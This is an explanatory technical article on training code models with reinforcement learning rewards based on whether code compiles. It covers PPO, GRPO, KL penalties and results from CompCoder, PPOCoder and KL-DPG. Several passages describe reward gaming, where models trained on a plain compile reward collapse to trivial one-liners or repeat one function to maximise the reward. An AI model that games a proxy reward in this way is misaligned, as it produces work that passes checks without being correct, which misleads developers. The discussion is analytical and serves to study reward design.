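# Rewarding Code Models for Code That Compiles: Methods, Measured Gains and the Errors They Remove

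## What a compiler checks and how its verdict becomes a reward

A compiler translates source code into a form a computer can run. It also checks the code, and if a check fails, it stops with an error message and produces nothing runnable. The small language models of a few years ago often wrote code that failed these checks. In *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked CodeGPT, a code model, to fill in the last 25 tokens (word fragments or symbols) of Python functions, and only 46.84% of the results compiled. To improve this, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. They based the score on the compiler's output. A compile reward is a training reward that depends on whether a program passes a compiler, parser or type checker, without running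 the program.

Compilation is an appealing reward largely because it doesn't require unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the right answer. Unit tests provide far more information, but someone has to write them. Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023) rewarded compilation when they trained models to translate programs between six languages, because their training data had no unit tests (*Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Where tests exist, a reward based on them can give its lowest score to code that fails to compile.

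### Where a program can fail before it runs

Rust is a good language for illustrating the stages because its compiler checks more than most. The order below follows the Rust Project's *Overview of the compiler*.

The compiler first parses the program by splitting its text into tokens and arranging them in an abstract syntax tree, which represents how the parts of the program nest. The program `fn main() { let x = (1 + 2; }` fails at this stage because the parenthesis before `1` is never closed.

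Name resolution connects each name to its declaration. The program `fn main() { println!("{}", total); }` is grammatical, but it never declares `total`. Rust's compiler resolves names in the same early phase as parsing.

Type checking verifies that each value is of a kind its use permits. For example, the compiler rejects `fn main() { let n: i32 = "seven"; }` because it assigns text to a variable declared as a 32-bit integer.

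Rust adds a check of its own, borrow checking, which tracks which variable owns each piece of data so that no part of a program can use memory after another part has given it up. In `fn main() { let a = vec![1]; let b = a; println!("{:?}", a); }`, the second statement moves the list from `a` to `b`, so the compiler rejects the third, which tries to print `a`. The same three steps would be harmless in Python or Java. Rust runs this check on a lower-level version of the program, a graph of the paths that execution can take, which it builds once it knows the types.

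Linking is the last stage at which a build can fail. After the compiler generates machine code, a linker joins the separately compiled pieces and libraries into one executable. The C program `int area(int w, int h); int main(void) { return area(2, 3); }` declares a function `area` but never defines it. It passes every earlier stage, but linking fails because there is no definition of `area`.

Whether a study catches this kind of fault depends on the command it ran. Rust's check-only builds and `gcc -c`, which compiles a C file without linking it, wouldn't detect that `area` is missing. Parsing and type checking are static checks, which test a program without running it. Linters, which flag suspicious constructs in otherwise valid code, also perform static checks, but the problems they report usually don't stop a program from compiling.

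This sequence of checks is awkward for training because it ends in a single bit, pass or fail. A program with one missing bracket and a program with forty type errors both fail to compile, and a model that fixes thirty-nine of the forty errors gets no reward until it fixes the last one.

### What "compiles" means in different languages

Python's compile step checks little beyond syntax. Wang and colleagues used Python's `codeop` module as their compiler. According to Zadka and Hudson's documentation for the module, *codeop*, its `compile_command` function returns a code object for valid Python, raises an error for invalid syntax or an invalid literal, and returns `None` for text that is the beginning of something valid. A researcher who bases a reward on this function has to decide how to score `None`. They also note that the parser can stop early and report success, so it may miss arbitrary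 garbage after a backslash and two newlines.

Shojaee and colleagues used a different module, *py_compile*, which turns a Python source file into byte-code, the intermediate form that the interpreter executes, and raises an exception if it cannot. Neither module looks up names or compares types. Both would reject `while True print('Hello world')`, which the *Errors and Exceptions* chapter of the official Python tutorial gives as a syntax error because it lacks a colon. The tutorial also explains that `4 + spam*3` with no `spam` defined and `'2' + 2` fail only on execution, so a Python compile reward gives either line full marks.

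Java's compiler, javac, rejects both undefined names and type mismatches. In C, whether the compiler rejects such errors has depended on its version. GCC, the GNU project's compiler collection, treated calls to undeclared functions and mix-ups between integers and pointers as warnings up to version 13, but its porting guide for version 14 lists both as errors. (Text in C is a pointer to characters, so assigning `"seven"` to an integer is such a mix-up.) According to the guide for version 15, GCC now also rejects `typedef int bool;`, once a common line in C programs, because the C23 standard makes `bool` a keyword.

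| Fault | Python (`codeop`, `py_compile`) | Java (javac) | C (gcc 13 and earlier) | C (gcc 14 and later) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing bracket | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Undeclared variable | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Call to an undeclared function | accepts | rejects | warns | rejects |
| Text assigned to an integer variable | accepts | rejects | warns | rejects |

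Compile rate, the share of generated programs that the chosen checker accepts, therefore depends on how much that checker checks. Shojaee and colleagues report compile rates for six target languages, using `py_compile` for Python, a pure syntax check (`php -l`) for PHP, javac for Java, the Mono compiler for C#, and gcc 7.5.0 for C and C++. A 90% compile rate is a much weaker result in Python than in C++, because `py_compile` misses errors that gcc catches. Those errors appear only when the code runs. In a separate evaluation with unit tests, Shojaee and colleagues' model before reinforcement learning translated Java functions into Python and C++, and 21.4% of the Python translations failed with a runtime error, compared with 1.8% of the C++ ones. They attribute the difference to Python's more permissive compilation.

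Compile rates from different papers can be hard to compare even within one language. Both groups tested Python completion on CodeSearchNet functions with the last 25 tokens hidden. Wang and colleagues kept functions of 64 to 96 tokens, while Shojaee and colleagues set only the lower limit and split the data differently. Yet the two papers report the same compile rates for four baseline models, to the second decimal. The later paper most likely copied these figures from the earlier one. If so, some rows of its table come from a different test set and a different checker. I would therefore put little weight on differences between papers. Comparing a model before and after training is reliable when the checker and tasks stay the same.

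### Four programs for one task

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list, and a model produces four attempts.

```python
# A
def largest(xs)
    return max(xs)

# B
def largest(xs):
    return maximum(xs)

# C
def largest(xs):
    return xs[0]

# D
def largest(xs):
    return max(xs)
```

Program A lacks a colon and does not compile. Program B compiles but crashes when a test calls it, because `maximum` is undefined. Program C runs without an error but returns the first number in the list, which is right for [9, 4] and wrong for [4, 9]. Program D is correct.

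A compile reward gives B, C and D the same score and A a lower one, although A is one character away from being correct and C takes the wrong approach. If the model had made the same mistakes in Java, javac would have rejected B as well, and the compile rate would have been 50% instead of the 75% in Python.

### From a verdict to a change in the model

A language model writes a program one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the task and the text so far, and a sampling procedure draws the next token from those probabilities. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, which is a rule for choosing the next action, and each action is a token.

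Each round of training starts by sampling a whole program. For a completion task, Wang and colleagues join the given beginning to the generated ending, because only the whole program can compile. The compiler checks the program, and the training code converts the result into a number. Wang and colleagues use +1 for a program that compiles and −1 for one that doesn't, as do Shojaee and colleagues when they have no unit tests. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of a high-scoring program more probable in their contexts and those of a low-scoring program less probable.

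The adjustment takes a small trick, since a compiler's verdict has no slope: nobody can compute how it would change if the weights moved slightly. Policy-gradient methods differentiate something else, the log-probability of the tokens that the model actually sampled, and use the score only as a multiplier. They push the weights in the direction that increases

Σₜ Aₜ · log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the task, yₜ is the token at step t, π is the policy's probability, and Aₜ is the advantage, the amount by which the outcome beat expectations. In the simplest version every token of a program shares one advantage. Program A's `return max(xs)` is flawless and loses probability anyway, because it sits in the same program as the missing colon. Only over many samples does the blame settle where it belongs, as good lines also turn up in programs that compile.

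### Keeping the model near its starting point

Left alone, this procedure will find whatever text the compiler accepts most reliably, and that need not be useful code (a blank file compiles in Python). Both research groups therefore keep a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before the reinforcement learning, and charge the policy for moving away from it. Wang and colleagues, who refresh their copy as training proceeds, write the modified reward as

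r − β · log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) )

with r the compiler's score, ρ the probability that the reference model gives the same program, and β a constant that sets the price. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Hence the name KL penalty.

How strict the KL penalty is depends on β. Moving from −1 to +1 raises the reward by 2 points. With β = 0.1, which Shojaee and colleagues used for code completion, the penalty cancels that gain once the log-ratio reaches 20. For a program of 100 tokens, that happens when the policy makes each token about 22% more probable, on average, than the reference model did. They set β to 0.01 for translation, where the average token could become about seven times as probable before the penalty cancelled the gain.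 Two papers can therefore both report "a KL penalty" even though one model was free to move much further from its reference model than the other.

Shojaee and colleagues apply the penalty at every token. They add the compiler's score only at the final token, along with two terms that reward the program for resembling a known correct solution, one for its syntax tree and one for how data flows between variables. These two terms make the results harder to interpret, because a higher compile rate may come partly from imitating the known solution.

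### PPO and GRPO

Both papers train with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adds a second learned component, the value function. It uses the unfinished program to predict the reward still to come. A token's advantage is roughly the reward that did come minus this prediction. If the value function already predicted +1 after `def largest(xs):`, a successful compilation produces an advantage near zero and changes the model little.

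PPO also limits how far one update can go. For each token it computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and it stops rewarding further movement once this ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, which Shojaee and colleagues set to 0.8–1.2. If a token has probability 0.10 and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.12 in that update brings no further gain. If the advantage is negative, there is no further gain from lowering it below 0.08. Their paper prints this as a ratio of log-probabilities, but standard PPO uses the probabilities themselves. Because the limit applies to each update separately, many small updates can still take the model far from the reference model. The KL penalty restrains this total drift.

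The value function requires a lot of computation. Wang, Zhangzeng and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Enhancing Code LLMs with Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, that it is often about as large as the policy and is hard to train when the only reward comes at the last token. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a value function. Instead, it samples several programs for the same task and uses their average reward as the expected reward. It also moves the KL term out of the reward and into the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

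The four programs form such a group. Under a compile reward they score −1, +1, +1 and +1, with an average of 0.5, so A has an advantage of −1.5 and the others have +0.5 each. (The original version of GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the sizes but not the signs.) The program that crashes and the one that gives a wrong answer are reinforced as much as the correct one. If the reward is instead 1 for passing all tests and 0 otherwise, the average is 0.25, so D has an advantage of +0.75 and A, B and C have −0.25 each. A graded reward, with separate values for a compile error, a runtime error, a failed test and full success, would give each of the four a different score.

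If all four programs had compiled, or none had, the compile reward would have given each an advantage of zero, and the model would have learned nothing about compiling from the group.

### How studies measure the result

Compile rate for the four programs is 3 out of 4, or 75%. The usual measure of working code is pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of k sampled programs passes all tests. With n samples for a task, of which c are correct, the standard estimate is

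pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over tasks, where C(n, k) counts the ways to choose k programs from n. Here n is 4 and c is 1, which gives a pass@1 of 25%, a pass@2 of 50% and a pass@4 of 100%. A high k flatters a model that is right occasionally, so a pass@80 and a pass@1 don't belong in the same comparison.

Studies report the pass rate among compiling programs less often, but for judging a compile reward it may be the most telling figure. It divides the programs that pass all tests by the programs that compile, so here it is 1 out of 3. With the same number of samples for every task, the measures are tied together:

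pass@1 = compile rate × pass rate among compiling programs

or 75% × 33% = 25% in the example. Suppose training teaches the model to write the missing colon, so that A turns into a second copy of D. The compile rate goes to 100%, pass@1 doubles to 50%, and the pass rate among compiling programs rises to 50% as well. Now suppose that training turns A into a second copy of C. The compile rate again goes to 100%, pass@1 stays at 25%, and the pass rate among compiling programs falls from 33% to 25%. A paper that reports only the compile rate cannot distinguish these two outcomes.

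## What theory predicts a compile reward can teach

In theory, perfect training with a KL penalty would shift the probability of program A, the one that doesn't compile, to B, C and D in proportion to the probabilities they already had. If the old model wrote each of the four programs a quarter of the time, the new model would write B, C and D a third of the time each. The compile rate would rise from 75% to 100% and pass@1 from 25% to 33%, but the pass rate among compiling programs would stay at 33%.

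### The ideal result of training

For each task, training with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

which is the average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model ρ. Suppose that π could be any probability distribution over programs. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best one with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces the rule that probabilities sum to 1. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

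r(y) − β · ( log( π(y) / ρ(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π\*(y) = ρ(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that no other policy does as well.

A reward of +1 for compiling and −1 for failing multiplies the probability of every compiling program by one factor and that of every failing program by a smaller one. The odds of compiling (the chance of compiling divided by the chance of failing) therefore grow by a factor of exp(2/β), while the ratio between the probabilities of any two compiling programs stays the same. Dymetman scores success as 1 and failure as 0, which makes the factor exp(1/β), so a β of 0.5 in his paper corresponds to a β of 1 here.

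If a model's programs compile 50% of the time and pass all tests 30% of the time, 60% of the compiling programs are correct. With β = 1, the odds of compiling rise from 1 to e², or about 7.4, and the compile rate rises to 7.4/8.4, or 88%. Since 60% of the compiling programs are still correct, overall correctness rises to 53%.

| β | Compile rate | Correct | Correct among compiling |
|---|---|---|---|
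| Before training | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 73% | 44% | 60% |
| 1 | 88% | 53% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 59% | 60% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 60% | 60% |

Correctness can't go above 60%. As β shrinks, the ideal policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the old model restricted to outputs that pass the check. Sampling from the old model and discarding whatever fails to compile would give the same programs, and here that takes two attempts on average. An ideal compile-only reward saves the extra attempts but doesn't make the model better at choosing the right algorithm.

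Filtering also incurs only a small KL penalty. The filtered model's divergence from the old model is the negative logarithm of the old compile rate, or 0.69 in the example. With β = 0.1, the value Shojaee and colleagues used for code completion, the penalty is 0.07 points of reward, while the average reward rises by a full point. A penalty of this size would not keep an ideal learner from writing code that compiles almost every time. If many compile errors remain after training at such a β, the cause is probably the optimizer or the network rather than the penalty.

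The compile rate that a given β produces depends on the model's starting rate. By Dymetman's formula, converted to a ±1 reward, reaching a 90% compile rate requires a β of about 0.46 if the model starts at 10%, and about 0.91 if it starts at 50%. He suggests choosing a target rate and calculating β from it.

The prediction holds for each task separately, so an average over tasks can shift even when the prediction is correct. Suppose a model compiles 90% of the time on an easy task, where 80% of its compiling programs are correct, and 10% of the time on a hard task, where only 20% are. Pooled over both tasks, 74% of compiling programs are correct. After perfect filtering, the hard task contributes as many compiling programs as the easy one, and the pooled figure drops to 50%. The model has not become worse at either task, and its average pass@1 has risen from 37% to 50%.

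### Where real training departs from the ideal

The derivation lets the probability of each program change freely. In a real network, these probabilities all depend on the same weights, so making one program more probable changes the probabilities of others too. This could make training better than filtering. A model that learns to refer to a variable by the name it declared will write more code that compiles and perhaps more that is correct, which would raise the pass rate among compiling programs. But a compile reward doesn't ensure this, and training could just as easily make short or trivial programs more probable.

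Training can also do much worse than filtering, because every compiling program gets the same reward and only the KL penalty favors variety. Suppose the trained model writes only one compiling program, which the old model wrote once in a million samples. If the old compile rate was 50%, the average reward rises from 0 to 1. The divergence is log(1,000,000), or 13.8, so with β = 0.01 the penalty is only 0.14 and the net score is 0.86. The filtered model would score 0.99, but 0.86 is still far better than the old model's 0. With β = 0.1, the same collapse would score −0.38, which is worse than not training at all.

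Dymetman argues that small values of β push real models toward this kind of collapse because a network can memorize a few valid outputs more easily than it can match the filtered model's probabilities at every branching point. He illustrates this with three-token sequences that are valid if the last token equals the first, a bit like matching brackets. His policy could see only the previous token when choosing the next one, so it couldn't represent the filtered model. At β = 0.1 it wrote 0, 0, 0 in 97% of samples, although nine sequences were valid.

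A transformer can see all the earlier tokens, so this toy model exaggerates the problem. But Dymetman found that gradient descent still collapsed at small β when the policy could see everything. Starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, which suggests that lowering β gradually may be safer than starting with a small β.

The difference shows up in pass@k. Filtering raises the probability of every correct program, so it can't lower pass@k for any task or k. If pass@k falls at large k after training, the model has lost some of its correct solutions.

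Wang and colleagues refresh the reference model during training. In the ideal case, each round applies the same filter again, multiplying the odds of compiling by exp(2/β) and leaving the ratios between the probabilities of compiling programs unchanged. In practice, if the model loses variety in one round, the next round's penalty keeps it close to that narrower version. Terms that reward similarity to a reference program, such as the two that Shojaee and colleagues use, change the target because they reward some compiling programs more than others.

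### Training directly toward the filtered model

Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints*, made the filtered model an explicit target. They wrote it as

p(x) = a(x) · b(x) / Z

where a(x) is the original model's probability for program x, b(x) is 1 if the program compiles and 0 otherwise, and Z is the original compile rate. Their original model had 117 million parameters and wrote short Python functions without any prompt. Python's `codeop` accepted 56% of them, so in the target each compiling function is 1/0.56, or about 1.8, times as probable as before.

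They trained toward this target with KL-adaptive distributional policy gradients (KL-DPG). The method draws samples from a proposal model q and raises the log-probability of each sample with weight a(x) · b(x) / q(x). At the start, q is a copy of the original model, so a compiling function has weight 1 and a failing one has weight 0. The training code periodically replaces q with the current policy if the policy has moved closer to the target. If q now writes a particular compiling function three times as often as the original model did, that function's weight falls to a third, whereas a plain compile reward stays the same however often the model writes it.

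For comparison, they trained two models with Reinforce, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, and no KL penalty. The first received b(x), a plain compile reward. Its compile rate rose quickly, but most of its functions became one-liners such as `def summary(self): return self._series`. The second received a(x) · b(x), which should favor programs that compile and resemble the original model's output. That reward is highest for the most probable compiling program, and the model reached a perfect compile rate by writing one small function, `set_OwnerId`, over and over. Only KL-DPG raised the compile rate while moving closer to the filtered model. It kept the original variety and shortened the functions only slightly.

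Korbak and colleagues also counted compile errors by type. Both KL-DPG and the plain compile reward reduced almost every type, so the error counts alone would not have shown that one of the two models had switched to one-liners.

KL-DPG also made held-out human code slightly more probable under the model, and Korbak and colleagues conjecture that compilability provides an extra training signal. But filtering out the model's non-compiling outputs would have had this effect by itself, because the held-out set contained only functions that compile. Filtering gives each of these functions 1.8 times its old probability. The experiment can't show whether the model became better at solving tasks, because it didn't test the model on any.

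A follow-up, *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021), gave the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo a function's name and arguments and had it write the body. Because the compile rate differs from prompt to prompt, the paper estimated Z for each prompt from a batch of samples. The compile rate rose from about 40% to about 65%. Perfect filtering would have reached 100%, so the method covered less than half the distance to the target it was designed to reach.

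The follow-up also tested a compile reward with a KL penalty, whose coefficient β adjusted automatically during training. In theory, the optimum for this objective preserves the ratios between the probabilities of compiling programs, but the trained model wrote long, repetitive functions with simple syntax trees. This result comes from one small model and one training recipe, but it is good reason not to assume that training with a KL penalty reaches the theoretical optimum. The follow-up did not test whether the functions worked either.

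*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a proof is valid if the checker accepts it. The paper reports a better trade-off between accuracy and variety than earlier methods. Lean is an unusually favorable case because passing the check and solving the task are nearly the same thing, while in Python they are very different.

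### When the signal vanishes

The ideal policy doesn't depend on how training finds it, but GRPO learns about compiling only from groups in which some programs compile and others don't. If each of G programs compiles independently with probability p, the chance of such an informative group is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With G = 8, about 99% of groups are informative at a compile rate of 50%, but only 34% are informative at 95% and 8% at 99%. The formula is symmetric, so 34% are also informative at a compile rate of 5%. Most groups are uninformative when the compile rate is above roughly 92% or below roughly 8%.

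A compile reward therefore provides less training signal as the compile rate approaches 100%. At a compile rate of 99%, about 8% of groups of eight contain both a program that compiles and one that doesn't. Groups of 64 would raise that share to 47%, but would require eight times as many samples per task.

These figures are optimistic if p is an average over tasks. A model whose code always compiles on half its tasks and never on the other half has an average compile rate of 50% but no informative groups. Measurements on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong answers show how much this unevenness matters. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) used the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B on 215,608 problems and calculated that 44% of groups of eight would carry no signal. Even with groups of 64 the share was 17%, largely because the model always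 solved some problems and never solved others. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports an actual training run with groups of eight in which the share of steps without a signal grew from 54% early to 62% late.

A group without a reward signal can still change the model. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that the KL term remains in the loss when every advantage is zero. This term pulls the model back toward the reference model, and so toward the reference model's rate of compile errors.

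When a group does split, the strength of the update depends on how evenly. Bay and Yearick prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, the first GRPO update on a group, leaving out the KL term, equals

√( k(G − k) ) / G × (s₊ − s₋)

where k programs succeed and s₊ and s₋ are the average directions in weight space that make the successful and unsuccessful programs more probable. The factor in front is the group's standard deviation. It is 0.5 for a group of eight that splits evenly and 0.33 for a group with one failure. GRPO's division by the standard deviation keeps this second figure fairly high. Without the division, as in a variant named Dr. GRPO, the factors would be 0.25 and 0.11.

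Another variant, DAPO, discards groups that provide no learning signal and samples new ones. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, it learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. If nearly all of a model's programs already compile, most of that extra sampling would go into finding rare syntax errors.

PPO has no groups whose advantages can all be zero, but it runs into a similar limit. If its value function predicts a 99% chance of compilation, a program that compiles has an advantage of about 0.02 and a rare failure has one of about −1.98, so nearly all the information comes from one sample in a hundred.

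### Partial credit when nothing passes

Unit tests have the opposite problem on hard tasks. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight programs contain no correct one, and the model learns nothing from those groups under a pass-or-fail reward. A graded reward still separates programs that compile from programs that don't. If half of the model's programs compile, the graded rewards differ within at least 99% of groups, so the model can learn from them.

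The update doesn't necessarily move the model toward a correct program. In the earlier example, A scores 0 for a compile error, B scores 0.2 for a crash and C scores 0.4 for a wrong answer. The average is 0.2, so the advantages before any division are −0.2, 0 and +0.2. The model learns to write more programs like C and fewer like A, even though A is missing only a colon.

The formula for the ideal policy shows what such grades are for. It multiplies the odds of a correct program against a wrong one by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference between their scores. As β shrinks, all the probability goes to correct programs, provided the reference model gives them any, and the lower grades stop mattering. So a compile grade cannot improve the ideal end point when tests are part of the reward. Its benefit, if it has one, is to provide a direction to learn in before correct programs turn up often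 enough. (Potential-based shaping, which rewards progress such as a falling number of compiler errors, aims to provide such a direction without changing which policy is best.)

GRPO complicates the choice of grades. Suppose only two grades occur in a group, and k of the G programs have the higher one. The gap between the grades appears in both the advantages and the standard deviation, so it cancels when GRPO divides one by the other. The advantages become

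+√( (G − k) / k ) for the higher grade and −√( k / (G − k) ) for the lower

whatever the grades are. In a group with four compile errors and four wrong answers, the wrong answers get +1 and the compile errors −1. In a group with four wrong answers and four correct programs, the correct ones get +1 and the wrong answers −1. Getting code to compile earns as much reinforcement as getting it right, even if the designer made the first step worth 0.1 points and the second worth 1. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a question with two possible answers, where only the sign of the reward difference remains in the objective.

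The size of the gap matters again when a group contains three or more different scores. If programs A, B, C and D score 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, C is average and has an advantage of zero, while D has +1.60. If C, which gives a wrong answer, scores 0.9 instead, its advantage rises to +0.87 and D's falls to +1.10. Generous partial credit thus reinforces a wrong program almost as strongly as the correct one in the same group.

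Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. For a ±1 compile reward and a large group, the gap between the advantages of compiling and failing programs is 2 at a compile rate of 50%, the same as the raw reward gap, and 4.6 at 95%. The penalty doesn't grow with it, so GRPO gives more weight to removing the last few compile errors than the formula with exp(2/β) suggests. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) proves that repeated GRPO updates with right-or-wrong rewards still converge to a success rate above the reference model's, although the exact value differs from the formula's.

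Work on execution speed gives some evidence of how partial rewards behave in practice. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that simply adding a bonus for short running time to a correctness reward had little effect, raising the share of programs that were correct and ranked among the fastest 30% of human solutions by 0.6 percentage points. They then replayed human solutions of varying quality through many alternative reward designs and trained models with some of these designs. The designs whose simulated pass rate rose most consistently with solution quality tended to produce the best models, with a rank correlation of 0.79.

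The result for speed grades may not carry over to compile grades, because speed grades rank programs that already work, while most programs ranked by compile grades don't. If it does carry over, a compile grade should help most on tasks where programs that compile are usually closer to a correct solution than programs that don't. This condition is plausible for a model that leaves many of its brackets unclosed, but much less plausible for one whose rare compile errors are typos in otherwise correct code.

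## Experiments that reward compilation without unit tests

In two early experiments, about half of the models' Python completions didn't compile before reinforcement learning. CompCoder (Wang et al.) and PPOCoder (Shojaee et al.) raised the compile rate above 94% without running any tests during training.

### CompCoder's three stages

CompCoder starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains CodeGPT (GPT-2 with further training on source code) to predict each next token in real Python functions.

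The next stage is reinforcement learning with PPO, using the +1/−1 compile reward and the KL penalty. Wang and colleagues used only a random 5% of the training data in each epoch of this stage to keep it stable. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) lists CompCoder and PPOCoder among the methods that still face sparse rewards and unstable training.

The third stage teaches the model to recognize its own compile errors. For each input, the model produces five candidates by beam search, which keeps the most probable partial texts at every step, and the compiler labels each candidate as compilable or not. A small two-layer network, the discriminator, reads the language model's internal representation of the final token and predicts the label. The loss for this stage is

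L = L_G + L_D

where L_G is the usual next-token error and L_D is the discriminator's error. L_D changes the weights of the language model as well as those of the discriminator, so the model itself learns to represent the difference between code that compiles and code that doesn't. After the first epoch, training alternates between reinforcement learning and this joint training.

CompCoder also uses the discriminator after training, when it generates five candidates and outputs the one that the discriminator scores as most likely to compile. CodeGPT had no such selector, so some of the gain in the headline comparison comes from choosing among candidates rather than from the reward. Without the selection, CompCoder's compile rate on 25-token completions was 83.14% instead of 94.48%. A learned selector is also an odd choice for Python, because `codeop` could check five short functions exactly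 and almost instantly. It would make more sense for a language whose compiler is slow or needs a whole project to run.

### CompCoder's results

For the completion task, Wang and colleagues took 50,000 functions that compiled and set aside 5,000 for testing. The model had to write the last 25, 30, 35, 40 or 45 tokens of each function. The last 45 tokens made up between 47% and 70% of the function. For the text-to-code task, the model wrote a whole function of 128 to 170 tokens from a description. This task used about 41,000 training pairs and 1,000 test pairs from the AdvTest dataset.

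| Task | Compile rate, CodeGPT | Compile rate, CompCoder | Edit similarity, CodeGPT | Edit similarity, CompCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion, last 25 tokens | 46.84% | 94.48% | 64.47 | 64.53 |
| Completion, average of five lengths | 44.18% | 89.18% | | |
| Function from a description | 70.3% | 96.2% | 61.82 | 62.74 |

The compile rate rose by 47 to 50 percentage points for completions of up to 40 tokens and by 33 points for completions of 45 tokens. CodeGPT started from a higher compile rate when it wrote whole functions than when it completed code. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because a completion has to fit the code before it.

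Edit similarity is higher when fewer single-character changes would turn the output into the original code. If the model had switched to trivial functions, as Korbak and colleagues' model did under a plain compile reward, this score would probably have dropped. But it is a poor measure of whether the code works. Writing `min(xs)` instead of `max(xs)` changes only two characters but makes the function wrong, and leaving out a bracket changes only one but stops the code from compiling. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that compilation doesn't guarantee correctness, and they left unit tests to future work.

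### How PPOCoder adds a reference solution

When no unit tests exist, Shojaee and colleagues give a finished program the reward

R = R_cs + R_ast + R_dfg

before the KL penalty. R_cs is the compile reward of +1 or −1, and the other two terms measure the match with the known correct solution, or reference:

R_ast = matching syntax sub-trees / all sub-trees in the reference

R_dfg = matching data-flow edges / all data-flow edges in the reference

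A data-flow edge records where a variable's value comes from. In `total = price + tax`, for example, one edge runs from `price` to `total` and another from `tax` to `total`.

Suppose the reference has ten sub-trees and four edges, and a translation matches eight of the sub-trees and three of the edges. The matching terms add 0.80 and 0.75, so the reward is 2.55 if the translation compiles and 0.55 if it doesn't. Each matching term lies between 0 and 1, so every compiling program gets a reward of at least 1 and every failing program gets at most 1. A failing program therefore never gets a higher reward than a compiling one, and similarity to the reference ranks the programs within each group.

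Both matching terms divide by the size of the reference, so a program that contains all of the reference's structure plus unnecessary code still gets the maximum score. A correct program can also lose points for taking a different approach. For example, a loop and a call to `max` can both find the largest number in a list, but their syntax trees have little in common.

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such rewards, classifies PPOCoder's matching terms as shaping, which is extra guidance for a model whose main reward is sparse. For translation, it recommends basing the primary reward on running the code wherever tests can check that the behavior is the same. In PPOCoder's test-free experiments, though, the reward's only information about the task comes from the reference.

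### More completions compile, but no more match the original

For the 25-token Python completions, Shojaee and colleagues started from a fine-tuned CodeT5 with 220 million parameters. They used 40,000 training functions, sampled three completions for each, and trained for up to six epochs.

| Measure | CodeT5 | PPOCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Compile rate | 52.14% | 97.68% |
| Exact match with the original | 42.61% | 42.63% |
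| Edit similarity | 68.54 | 69.22 |

The test set had about 5,000 functions. After training, roughly 2,300 more compiled, but only about one more matched the original code exactly.

All the original functions compile, so every completion that exactly matches one does too. This lets us calculate that only 17% of the other completions compiled before reinforcement learning, compared with 96% afterwards. These completions account for essentially the whole gain.

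Some of these completions may be correct, since there is usually more than one way to finish a function. Shojaee and colleagues argue that the steady similarity scores rule out simple, arbitrary code that happens to compile, which seems fair. But if many of the failing completions had matched the original code except for a missing bracket, learning to close brackets should have produced many new exact matches. Either training made the code grammatical without recovering the original, or it lost about as many exact matches as it gained. Only unit tests could show how many of the 2,300 functions work.

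### Translation gains, and which way the table reads

The translation experiments used XLCoST (Zhu, Jain and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of solutions to the same programming problems in several languages. Shojaee and colleagues kept only programs that compile and trained a separate model for each translation direction between their six languages. They report average compile-rate gains of 22.22 points for Java, 21.62 for Python, 13.20 for C#, 9.92 for C++, 7.46 for PHP and 6.11 for C.

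These are almost certainly gains for translation *out of* each language, although the paper's text describes them as gains for translation *into* each language. The averages come from the rows of the results table, which the caption labels as target languages. However, in a separate experiment on Java-to-Python translation, the full system reached a compile rate of 0.921. That matches the 92.14% in the table's Java row and Python column, rather than the 92.70% in the Python row and Java column, so the rows must be the source languages.

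*CodeGeeX* (2023) also suggests that the rows in PPOCoder's table are source languages. It reprints similarity scores for older models from the XLCoST paper and reports that the CodeGeeX model lost to a baseline when translating PHP to Python. Its table supports that statement only if the rows are source languages. PPOCoder's table has some of the same values in the same cells, such as 21.84 for CodeBERT in the C++ row and C column.

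Each figure below is the unweighted average of one column of the results, covering translation into one language from each of the other five.

| Language | Translating from it | Gain (points) | Translating into it | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 62.5% → 72.4% | 9.9 | 63.8% → 75.2% | 11.4 |
| Java | 64.7% → 87.0% | 22.2 | 63.7% → 77.8% | 14.1 |
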